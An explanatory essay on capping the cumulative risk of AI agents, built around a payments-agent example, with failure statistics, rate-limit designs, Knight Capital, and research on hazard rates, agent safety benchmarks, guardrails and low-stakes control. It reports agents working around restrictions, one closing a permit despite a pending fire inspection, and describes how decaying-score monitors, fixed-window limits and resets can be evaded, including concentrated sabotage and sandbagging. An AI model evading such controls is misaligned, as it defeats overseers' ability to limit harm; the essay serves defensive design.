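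An operator can rarely assume that an agent will stop by itself. Some agents repeat actions that have already failed, and one of OpenAI's models worked around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted. If an agent has passed its limit of 25 transfers, the operator has little reason to expect it to stop at 26. This is a good reason to set the limit in advance and enforce it from outside the agent.

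### Choices that nobody is asked to make

In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in markets, which he called the tyranny of small decisions. He first thought of it when Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers' decisions about how to make each trip had together helped determine whether the trains would keep running, but nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to lose the service.

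Kahn argues, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, the market may respond with a large change *X*, equal to 100*x*, that those consumers might not have voted for if asked. This can happen without any of them making a mistake in their own purchases, because each purchase only lets them express a view about *x*.

This is another reason to doubt P3, and it suggests a remedy, which is to ask someone to decide whether the total is acceptable. In the payments example, a reviewer may have approved a $200 transfer 500 times without anyone deciding whether the agent should be able to send $100,000. The finance director might well have said no if asked.

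### Why a cut-off need not be exact

The company should therefore judge the whole series of transfers, or the policy that allows it, as well as each transfer. Adding a limit of 25 transfers to the $200 rule makes it a very different policy, although the first 25 transfers might be the same with or without the limit.

When judging the series as a whole, the company needs a cut-off only where the total could become unacceptable and it can't rely on anyone to notice in time. Ten thousand correct payments of genuine invoices may do no harm, so a long series doesn't always need a low limit.

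Suppose the company is confident that 30 unattended transfers would be acceptable and that 60 would not, but can't say where between them the problem starts. It sets the limit at 25. A supplier whose invoice would be the 26th could fairly object that 26 transfers are no more dangerous than 25. The company can agree, but the supplier with the 27th invoice could say the same about 27 and 26, and so on up to 60. The company has to stop somewhere before then, and it knows 25 is acceptable. It doesn't have to show that 25 is better than 24 or 26.

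The philosopher Duncan Macintosh goes further and suggests that the self-torturer could pick her stopping point at random from a range she knows to be safe. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that she may stop at any acceptable point, but they deny that it would be irrational for her to stop one setting after the one she picked.

A limit chosen this way will sometimes block a harmless payment. The company may then want to make an exception, and whoever decides should treat this as a choice about the total too. Raising the limit to 30 is a decision to accept 30 transfers. If the company instead approves one more transfer whenever a supplier asks, it has no limit, even if every request is reasonable.

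## How small risks grow with repetition

A limit of 25 or 30 transfers also limits how many chances the payments agent gets to make a rare, serious mistake. Suppose fraudsters sometimes send the company forged invoices, and the agent pays one in every 10,000 transfers on average. A reviewer would have little reason to stop any single transfer over a risk that small. But an agent that makes a transfer every ten seconds will make 10,000 in about 28 hours.

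### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the chance that one action causes a failure, so that the chance it doesn't is 1 − *p*. Suppose also that the actions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that *n* actions all go well is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A simpler formula, called the union bound, gives an upper limit on this chance. Adding up the separate chances of failure for all *n* actions gives *np*. This total may be too high, because it counts a run with two failures twice, but it can't be too low. Unlike the first formula, the union bound holds whether or not the actions are independent.

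For a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the two formulas give:

| Transfers | Time at one every ten seconds | Chance of at least one failure, if independent | Upper limit (*np*, at most 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 11.6 days | over 99.99% | 100% |

The results are almost the same when *np* is small, so the simpler formula is good enough for most planning. *np* is also the average number of failures, which again holds even if the failures aren't independent. Over 10,000 transfers, the agent pays one forged invoice on average, but 37% of runs that long contain none and 26% contain two or more.

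If some actions are riskier than others, the operator can add up their individual risks. Suppose 9,900 of the transfers go to established suppliers, with a risk of one in a million each, and 100 go to new suppliers, with a risk of one in a thousand each. The total is 0.0099 + 0.1, or about 11%. Payments to new suppliers are 1% of the transfers but account for over 90% of the risk, so limiting only those payments would achieve most of what limiting all transfers could.

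### When failures share a cause

Failures in the same run often have a common cause. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of loading a corrupted supplier list when it starts. If it does, it sends every payment in that run to the wrong account, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. Each payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the chance of any failure in a run of 10,000 payments is also 1 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, that chance would be 63%.

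The average is still one failure per run, because the rare bad run contains 10,000 failures and sends $2 million to the wrong accounts. An operator who wrongly assumes the failures are independent would expect trouble far too often and badly underestimate its size. A total limit of 25 transfers wouldn't make the corrupted list less likely, but it would cap the loss at $5,000.

If each action fails with chance *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, depending on how the failures are related.

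Safeguards are also weaker when they fail for the same reason. Suppose two automated checkers each miss 1 in 100 forged invoices. If their mistakes are independent, a forgery gets past both 1 time in 10,000. If both use the same language model and the same forged letterhead fools it, the second checker could add almost no protection, leaving the rate close to 1 in 100.

### What testing can establish

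The company doesn't know *p* in advance and has to estimate it from trials. Suppose it runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. That doesn't show that *p* is zero, since a small risk can easily go unseen. To find the largest *p* that still fits the result reasonably well, statisticians usually solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The 95% upper bound on the risk *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true risk were higher than that, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%. A single failure in the *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

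This makes large deployments very hard to test. Suppose a company wants the total risk over a million actions to stay under 1%. By the union bound, *p* must be at most 0.01 divided by a million, or 1 in 100 million. To show this, the company would need 300 million clean trials, or 95 years of testing at one trial every ten seconds. It could run trials in parallel, but it would still have to produce hundreds of millions of realistic test invoices.

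For a 1% target, the number of clean trials needed is 300 times the number of actions the agent will take. A limit of 25 transfers therefore requires only 7,500 clean trials, or about 21 hours of testing. With this limit, an ordinary test can check whether the agent meets the target, although the limit doesn't make any single transfer safer.

Testing whole runs also helps. The company could organise its 7,500 transfers as 300 runs of 25 and treat each run as one trial. If all 300 are clean, the chance that a run contains a failure is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds even if failures within a run share a cause, as long as the runs are independent of one another.

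That condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the company tests 300 invoices from only 20 suppliers, and the agent's errors depend entirely on the layout of a supplier's invoices. The company has then tested only 20 layouts. It may believe it has shown that errors are rarer than 1%, but its 95% bound on the share of layouts that cause errors is about 14%. The trials must also resemble real use, and they can't cover a method of fraud that someone invents after the trials end.

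### Whether the risk changes during a run

So far *p* has been the same for every action. An agent might instead become more reliable as it learns how a task works, or less reliable as its mistakes pile up. The hazard rate describes this. It is the chance of failure in the next step, given no failure so far. If the hazard rates are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is

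1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ).

This formula is exact even if the steps depend on one another, because each hazard rate is conditional on the earlier steps. If all the hazard rates equal *p*, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The debate about how agents' hazard rates behave has drawn mostly on METR's time-horizon data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the rate is constant. On this view an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, and it has a half-life *T*, as a radioactive atom does. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

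*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any one of them fails the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's suggestion would also mean that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% task length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

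In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ),

where *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the direction of the hazard rate. The rate falls over time if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

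The difference matters in practice. For an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks, the two hypotheses give:

| | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length with 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Task length with 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Success rate on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard rate is better for very long tasks and worse for short ones, because more of the risk comes at the start. The estimates are least certain for high success rates. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two curves' estimates of the task length with 99% success differ by a factor of 20. These curves are therefore unsuitable for estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000.

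### Why the curves cannot settle the question

The average hazard rate across a group of tasks can fall over time even when the rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure each minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. In the first minute the average is 5.5%. After 30 minutes the agent is still working on about 74% of the easy tasks but only 4% of the hard ones, so the average among the remaining tasks is 1.5%. It fell because most of the hard tasks had already failed.

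Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Each task in METR's data has only one length, so the curve combines what happens during a task with differences between tasks. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the tasks differ enough, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 can come from tasks in which the true *k* is 0.6 or any higher number. The hazard rate within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal which.

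Repeated runs of the same task can help show how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Zhao's method compares the chance that two runs of a task both succeed with the chance that one run of a longer task succeeds. Two runs carry twice the accumulated risk of one. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the accumulated risk, so two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one run of a 60-minute task. The matching task would be shorter if the rate rises (about 42 minutes with *k* = 2) and longer if it falls (two hours with *k* = 0.5).

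Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate for any model. In the older release, results for the five most capable models pointed to a rising rate. These results came from pairs of runs in different batches, since runs started together might share a fault in the test system that would make the hazard rate appear to rise when it doesn't. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way showed a rising rate. In a separate analysis restricted to tasks whose human times METR had measured instead of estimated, none of the ten models showed a rising rate.

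We would expect the rate to rise if early errors cause later ones. But Zhao's method assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that a long task starts out like a short one. The result would look the same if longer tasks were just harder per minute. Zhao also had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and write the code, then checked their work, so an independent replication would be useful. A better test would observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao cites experiments, including some by Sinha and colleagues, that study the question directly by scoring errors at each step or varying a task's length.

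For now, the constant rate is a convenient assumption with little evidence for it, and the case for a falling rate is much weaker than it was.

### From failed tasks to harmful actions

All these data measure how often agents fail to complete tasks, not how often they cause harm. An agent can fail harmlessly, for instance by giving up, or do harm while completing a task. A task also fails only once, whereas an agent that has paid one forged invoice may go on to pay another. METR measures tasks in human working time, while limits are usually set as a number of actions. The company therefore can't use the estimates of *k* to work out how the risk of a bad payment changes between transfer 10 and transfer 1,000.

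The problem of mixed tasks does apply here. Suppose the company stops any run in which the agent pays a forged invoice, and finds that incidents become rarer after the first day. Runs that involved risky suppliers would mostly have ended on the first day, leaving the runs with safer ones. The company might mistake the drop in incidents for evidence that an agent with a clean first day can safely have a higher limit. If it then gave a surviving agent some new suppliers, the risk could return to its first-day level.

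Even when the hazard rate really falls, the chance of failure can approach 100% as the run goes on, as it does with a Weibull curve and *k* = 0.6. It levels off below 100% only if the hazard rates shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite.

An operator who doesn't know how the hazard rate changes can still use the union bound. If the rate never exceeds *h* during the run, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is at most *nh*. Being confident about *h* is hard because the trials have to cover late stages of long runs as well as early ones.

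### Tests of unsafe behaviour over several steps

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested whether longer interactions lead to more unsafe behaviour. They gave agents simulated tools and a task with a safety boundary. A second language model played a user who pushed the agent to cross it, and a judge model labelled the whole interaction safe or unsafe. In one scenario, an agent handled a building permit. The permit's summary listed all inspections as complete, but the records showed that a fire inspection was still pending. The user mentioned a deadline, asked the agent not to reopen the review and finally told it to update the permit. The agent had looked at the records but closed the permit anyway.

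The main test allowed up to four turns. The researchers also ran 180 scenarios with five models twice, once with up to four turns and once with up to ten. The share of unsafe interactions rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if the extra turns had no effect.

Most of the clear increase came from scenarios about long tasks in which small errors accumulate. The unsafe share in those scenarios rose from 22 of 35 to 28 of 35. It stayed at 22 of 35 in scenarios about agents drifting from their original goal.

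The overall rise is much smaller than the repeated-risk formula would predict. If every turn carried the same independent risk, 43.3% over four turns would imply a risk of about 13% per turn and 76% over ten turns. One likely reason is that scenarios differ, and an agent that resists the pressure for four turns will often keep resisting. Some interactions also ended before reaching the maximum number of turns. In a separate review of 170 unsafe interactions from the main test, Jia and colleagues found that 93 had gone wrong within two turns.

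The experiment supports the view that length adds some risk, but it can't be used to estimate a hazard rate for the payments agent, because ten turns under constant pressure are very different from thousands of routine actions. The researchers also included extra scenarios of the two kinds they expected to be most sensitive to length. The labels are also imperfect. When people labelled 160 of the four-turn interactions, their individual judgments matched the judge model's 78% of the time.

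Another approach is to model how an agent moves towards a violation step by step. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. At each step they noted the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They combined these into five risk levels, from safe to violated.

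They then fitted an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. An absorbing level is one the agent can't leave, and here "violated" is the only one, because a sent email can't be taken back. They estimated the chance of each move from the recorded runs. Raising the matrix of these chances to the *n*th power gives the chance of a violation within *n* steps. An agent at the "mild" level, for example, had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step and a 46% chance within five.

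In the model, every agent that runs forever eventually commits a violation. This result follows from how the researchers built the chain, so it is not a finding about agents. Every other level can lead to a violation, and the chain has no level for a task that ends safely. The real runs lasted 2 to 25 steps, and nearly half ended without a violation.

The differences between types of task are more informative:

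| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% |

In communication tasks, an agent that had reached the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% whatever level the agent had reached. A company that used one risk estimate for all its agents would be far too strict with some and far too lenient with others.

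The absolute figures may be too high. The researchers built opportunities for violations into the tasks, and their labels mostly depend on which tools and files an agent used. The labels don't show whether an agent removed the private details from a summary before emailing it, so some of the violations may have been harmless. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that only the current level matters, although adding the previous level didn't improve the detection of violations.

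Dhodapkar and Pishori used the model to build a monitor that warns when a violation becomes likely. On 72 runs set aside for testing, it caught 94.7% of the runs with violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the others. A language model that judged each step without memory of earlier ones caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. This fits the expectation that per-action checks miss harm that builds up over several steps. But the comparison favours the monitor, because the monitor sorts actions by much the same rules the researchers used to label the runs.

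### A bound on the risk of each decision

All the estimates so far are averages over many actions or runs. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose bounding the risk of each action just before the agent takes it.

Bengio and colleagues' system considers many theories of how the world works and updates the weight of each one as evidence comes in. Suppose an agent receives a message, apparently from a supplier, with new bank details. One theory, with a weight of 95%, is that the message is genuine and paying is safe. Another, with a weight of 5%, is that a fraudster sent it and paying has a 90% chance of causing harm. The weighted average risk is 4.5%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would let the payment through. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible, which here is 90%,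 so the guardrail blocks the payment.

A number *α* determines which theories count as plausible. A theory stays on the list if its weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory stays on the list for the whole run, however long it lasts. While it is on the list, the highest risk that any listed theory predicts is never lower than the true risk.

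The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on an online forum, argues that checking this in an open-ended setting is as hard as the original safety problem. That seems right for fraud, where the true explanation may be a scheme nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues state the condition and list ways of relaxing it among the problems still to solve. They also acknowledge that finding the most cautious plausible theory could take too much computation.

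If the condition holds, the guarantee covers the accuracy of each risk estimate, but the risks still add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. They tested their guardrails in a simple game in which an agent chose among ten options at each of up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With the threshold at 10%, explosions were frequent even when the guardrail used the true risk of every option, but they almost disappeared when the threshold was low enough.

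The union bound gives a limit for the whole series. If the guardrail blocks every action with an estimated risk above *C*, the chance of any harm in *n* actions is at most

*δ* + *nC*.

With *δ* at 0.1% and *C* at 1 in 10,000, a company that wants to keep the total under 1% can allow at most 90 actions. To allow 1,000, it would have to lower *C* to 9 in a million, and the guardrail would then block more genuine payments too.

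## Limits on how often an agent may act

A rate limit gives people time to notice a bad payment and stop the agent before it sends more. How much time they get depends partly on the kind of rate limit. The three usual kinds apply a limit of "10 a day" differently, and one of them can allow 20 transfers in just over three minutes.

### Three ways to count

A fixed window divides time into equal periods, such as calendar days, and counts the actions in each. The company's ledger then stores only one number. Each transfer adds 1, the system blocks further transfers once the number reaches 10, and the number resets to zero at midnight. Web servers often limit requests in a similar way. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is drafting a standard for how servers report such limits to other software. Its *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026) gives 10 requests per second as an example.

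A fixed window is weakest at its reset. *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header* (2026), a comment on the proposal, describes how a client can make a burst of requests, wait for the reset and then make another burst. The wait is very short if the first burst comes just before the reset. The payments agent could send 10 transfers just before midnight and 10 just after, for a total of $4,000. A company that wants at most 10 transfers in any 24 hours would have to set its fixed-window limit to 5 a day.

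A sliding window avoids this problem by recording the time of every transfer. Before each new one, the system counts the transfers in the previous 24 hours and refuses if there are already 10, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 10. An agent that sends 10 at 11:55 p.m. must wait until 11:55 p.m. the next day to send another. The ledger has to store up to 10 timestamps instead of a single count. The extra storage is small for payments but can matter for a server with millions of clients.

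The third kind is the token bucket, which the networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes as an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate *r*. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and any extra are lost. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for the next one. The burst allowance *b* therefore limits how many actions the agent can take at once, and the refill rate *r* limits how fast it can keep acting afterwards.

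To find the most actions a token bucket allows in any period of length *T*, let *n* be the number of actions in that period. Then

tokens at the end = tokens at the start + tokens added − *n*.

The bucket starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rT*. It can't end with fewer than zero, so

*n* ≤ *b* + *rT*.

An agent that starts with a full bucket can reach this limit (rounded down to a whole number) by using all its tokens at once and then each new one as soon as it arrives.

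With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10 a day, the payments agent can make up to 20 transfers in 24 hours. To guarantee at most 10, the company needs *b* + *r* to be no more than 10, for example a burst of 4 and a refill of 6 a day. The table shows the most transfers each kind of limit allows:

| Limit | In 4 minutes | In 24 hours | In 3 days | In 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 per calendar day | 20 | 20 | 40 | 3,660 |
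| Sliding window, 10 in any 24 hours | 10 | 10 | 30 | 3,650 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 10, *r* = 10 a day | 10 | 20 | 40 | 3,660 |
| Token bucket, *b* = 1, *r* = 10 a day | 1 | 11 | 31 | 3,651 |

The choice matters a great deal over a few minutes and hardly at all over a year.

A token bucket also needs very little storage, because the system only has to store when the bucket will next be full. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10 a day, each transfer moves that time 2.4 hours later, and the system refuses any transfer that would move it more than 24 hours into the future. Programmers call this version the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA).

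Network engineers sometimes combine two limits, one for short periods and one for long periods. A presentation for IEEE 802, a committee that sets standards for local networks, gives the resulting bound as the smaller of *M* + *pT* and *b* + *rT*, where *p* is a peak rate and *M* is the size of the largest packet. The company could likewise add a second bucket that holds one token and refills every ten minutes. The first 10 transfers would then take at least 90 minutes instead of 90 seconds, and someone might see the first transfer before the tenth went out.

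### The damage before correction

The correction delay, *D*, is the time between a harmful action and the moment someone notices the behaviour and changes it. If each action does at most *h* of harm and the harms add up, a token bucket limits the loss to

(*b* + *rD*)*h*.

Suppose the agent starts paying a fraudster, and the company needs three days to notice and stop it. With *b* = 10 and *r* = 10 a day, the agent can make at most 10 + 10 × 3 = 40 transfers, so the company loses at most $8,000. Without a rate limit, an agent making one transfer every ten seconds could lose the company about $5.2 million.

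The company can reduce the loss by lowering the rate or by reacting faster. Stopping the agent after one day instead of three would reduce the maximum loss to $4,000. But even an immediate response to the first complaint may come too late to prevent the initial burst of 10, which can cost up to $2,000.

The correction delay includes the time people spend working out what is wrong while the agent keeps acting. A company that pauses payments at the first sign of trouble and then investigates therefore has a shorter delay than one that investigates first.

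### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unwanted trading. The software responsible was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, but it repeated a routine action very quickly without an effective limit. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated and gave a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

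Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router could split a customer's order into smaller orders and send them to different exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to limit the total traded for each order. The counter added up the shares already traded, and Power Peg stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

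In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so on 1 August orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

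The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The eventual loss averaged about $115 per trade, less than the payments agent could lose on a single transfer.

Knight had a control that capped the price on each order, but it didn't apply to these orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. The firm relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

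The response was also slow. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the router while it was still running. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

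A rate limit would have reduced the loss even if Knight had reacted no faster. A limit of 1,000 trades a minute would have held the router to about 45,000 trades in 45 minutes, which at $115 each would have cost about $5 million. The loss might have been even lower, because Knight's own trading was moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. But such a low limit could have interfered with normal business, since the router usually handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. The old counter would have been a better safeguard, because it would have stopped only the excess trades.

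A US rule already required brokers to do more than check each order. They needed controls to catch erroneous orders, individually or over a short period, and to block orders that would exceed a total credit or capital threshold. Knight settled for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the rule.

### Low-stakes decisions

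Knight's loss depended on how much harm each action could do and how many actions took place before anyone stopped them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the same two quantities in 2021 to define the low-stakes setting formally. His proposal concerns AI systems that developers keep retraining while the systems are in use:

- *ρ* is the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, if the system behaves well from then on.
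- *k* is the latency, or the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one.
- *T* here is the total number of decisions, not a length of time.

The target is a total outcome within a constant multiple of *ρk*√*T* of what a well-behaved system would achieve. Here *ρk* is the damage a system can do before retraining, and a setting counts as low-stakes when *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake.

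For the payments agent, *ρ* is $200 if a bad transfer has no further effects. Suppose retraining takes three days. The token bucket limits *k* to 40 and *ρk* to $8,000, the same as the earlier bound on the loss. Without a rate limit, *k* is 25,920 and *ρk* is about $5.2 million. A rate limit can therefore turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one without changing the agent.

Because of the square root, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. Christiano's target takes a while to become useful, though, because an agent that can lose at most *ρ* on each decision can't lose more than *ρT* over *T* decisions. If the constant is 1, the target is lower than *ρT* only when *T* is greater than *k*². With *k* = 40, that takes 1,600 decisions, or 160 days at 10 a day. With *k* = 25,920, it takes 672 million decisions, or 213 years at one every ten seconds.

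Christiano argues that ordinary training could reach the target if developers had a correct objective. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected outcome if the system makes decision *y* at step *t* and behaves perfectly afterwards. Let *y*ₜ be the decision it actually makes and *ŷ*ₜ the best one. The shortfall from one decision is

*U*ₜ(*ŷ*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ).

*U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) assumes perfect behaviour from the next step on, so it equals *U*ₜ₊₁(*ŷ*ₜ₊₁). When we add up the shortfalls, each negative term therefore cancels the next positive one, leaving the outcome with perfect decisions throughout minus the actual outcome. So if training keeps the shortfall from each decision small, it also keeps this difference small.

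The √*T* comes from a standard result about systems that learn from each decision. It applies to convex problems, where gradual improvement can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano expects a similar result to hold there but doesn't have a proof. He also acknowledges that developers can't calculate *U*ₜ exactly, since the effects of a decision may not appear for years. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control before the developers can retrain it.

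The need for a correct objective is a serious limitation. Christiano warns that even if safeguards made every large change slow, a situation could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. A rate limit gives people time, but they can use it only if they recognise that something is wrong, and the correction delay continues until someone does.

### Harmless steps towards a catastrophe

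Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers, and the company keeps 100 backup copies of its records. Deleting one copy does no harm while others remain, but deleting all 100 destroys the records and costs the company $10 million. The agent can delete 10 copies immediately and 10 more each day, so it needs at least nine days to delete them all. A three-day correction delay would be short enough to save the records if it started with the first deletion. But if the company waits for a loss before it investigates, it will see nothing wrong until the records are gone.

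This case is not low-stakes by Christiano's formal definition, even though no small number of deletions does any damage. The first 99 deletions cost almost nothing if the agent behaves well afterwards, because it would then restore the copies, but the hundredth costs $10 million. Since *ρ* has to cover every decision in the run, it is also $10 million.

One remedy is to treat each deletion as a loss of $100,000 when it happens. Training would then discourage the first deletion, and *ρ* would fall to $100,000. But somebody has to know in advance that the copies matter together, which is realistic for backups but much harder for a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

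Another remedy is to reset the situation regularly. If the company restored every copy once a week, the agent could delete at most 10 + 10 × 7 = 80 copies before the next reset, and the records would survive.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on resets of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if a separate checking process finds it true in each of several rounds.

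The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which one wins. If this works, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share *ε* of cases, and continued training keeps the share that low during use. Buhl and colleagues then treat each remaining mistake as if a hostile and highly capable system had chosen it. Even then, the agent is safe if sabotage requires at least *Z* bad actions and the agent can't take that many in one run.

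Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, *ε* is 0.1% and *Z* is 50. The agent will average 10 mistakes per run. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is far below one in a billion. But an agent that makes 50 mistakes in every fifth run and none in the others has the same average. A hostile system might well concentrate its mistakes like this, so a low average doesn't show that sabotage is unlikely.

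Resets prevent mistakes from accumulating across runs. Without them, an average of 200 mistakes would accumulate over 20 runs, four times the number needed for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues list ways this protection could fail. An agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model. The agent could also become more capable through training and need fewer bad actions to commit sabotage. The sketch leaves open how to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as statements that are slightly misleading but not false.

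Buhl and colleagues also adapt Christiano's bound to an objective that is wrong in a share *ε*′ of cases:

*O*(*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*).

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If *ρ* is $200, *ε*′ is 0.1% and the constant is 1, the term adds 20 cents per transfer, or $200,000 over a million transfers. Slowing the agent down postpones this loss but doesn't reduce it. Buhl and colleagues consider the overall argument weak with current techniques, partly because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model isn't deliberately underperforming during training.

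### Losses that nobody corrects

Ten $200 transfers a day add up to $730,000 a year. If the agent is paying a fraudster and nobody notices, the rate limit will permit all of it. Lowering the limit to one transfer a day would still permit $73,000 a year, and would probably delay many genuine payments. Any rate limit above zero allows an unlimited total if the agent runs for long enough. A fixed budget that the company renews every month has the same weakness.

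Some monitors have this weakness even though their designers describe them as tracking accumulated risk. They give the agent a score that rises with each risky action and fades over time. Such a score works like a rate limit, and the proof is short. Suppose each transfer adds *x* to a score *S*, which otherwise loses *λS* a day, and the monitor refuses any transfer that would take the score above a threshold *θ*. Over *T* days, *n* transfers add *nx*. The score is never above *θ*, so it loses at most *λθT*. It starts at zero or more and ends at *θ* or less, so

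*nx* ≤ *θ* + *λθT*.

Dividing by *x* gives

*n* ≤ *θ*/*x* + (*λθ*/*x*)*T*.

This is the token bucket's guarantee, with a burst allowance of *θ*/*x* and a refill rate of *λθ*/*x*.

A slow enough series of actions never reaches the threshold. If the agent waits *g* days between transfers, a share *q* = *e*^(−*λg*) of the score remains each time. Just after a transfer, the score is

*x*(1 + *q* + *q*² + …),

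which never exceeds *x*/(1 − *q*). Suppose each transfer adds 1 point, the threshold is 5 and the score halves every day. With eight hours between transfers, *q* is 0.794 and the score stays below 4.85 forever. The agent could make 1,095 transfers a year, worth $219,000, without ever setting off the monitor. If the score never faded, the monitor would refuse the sixth.

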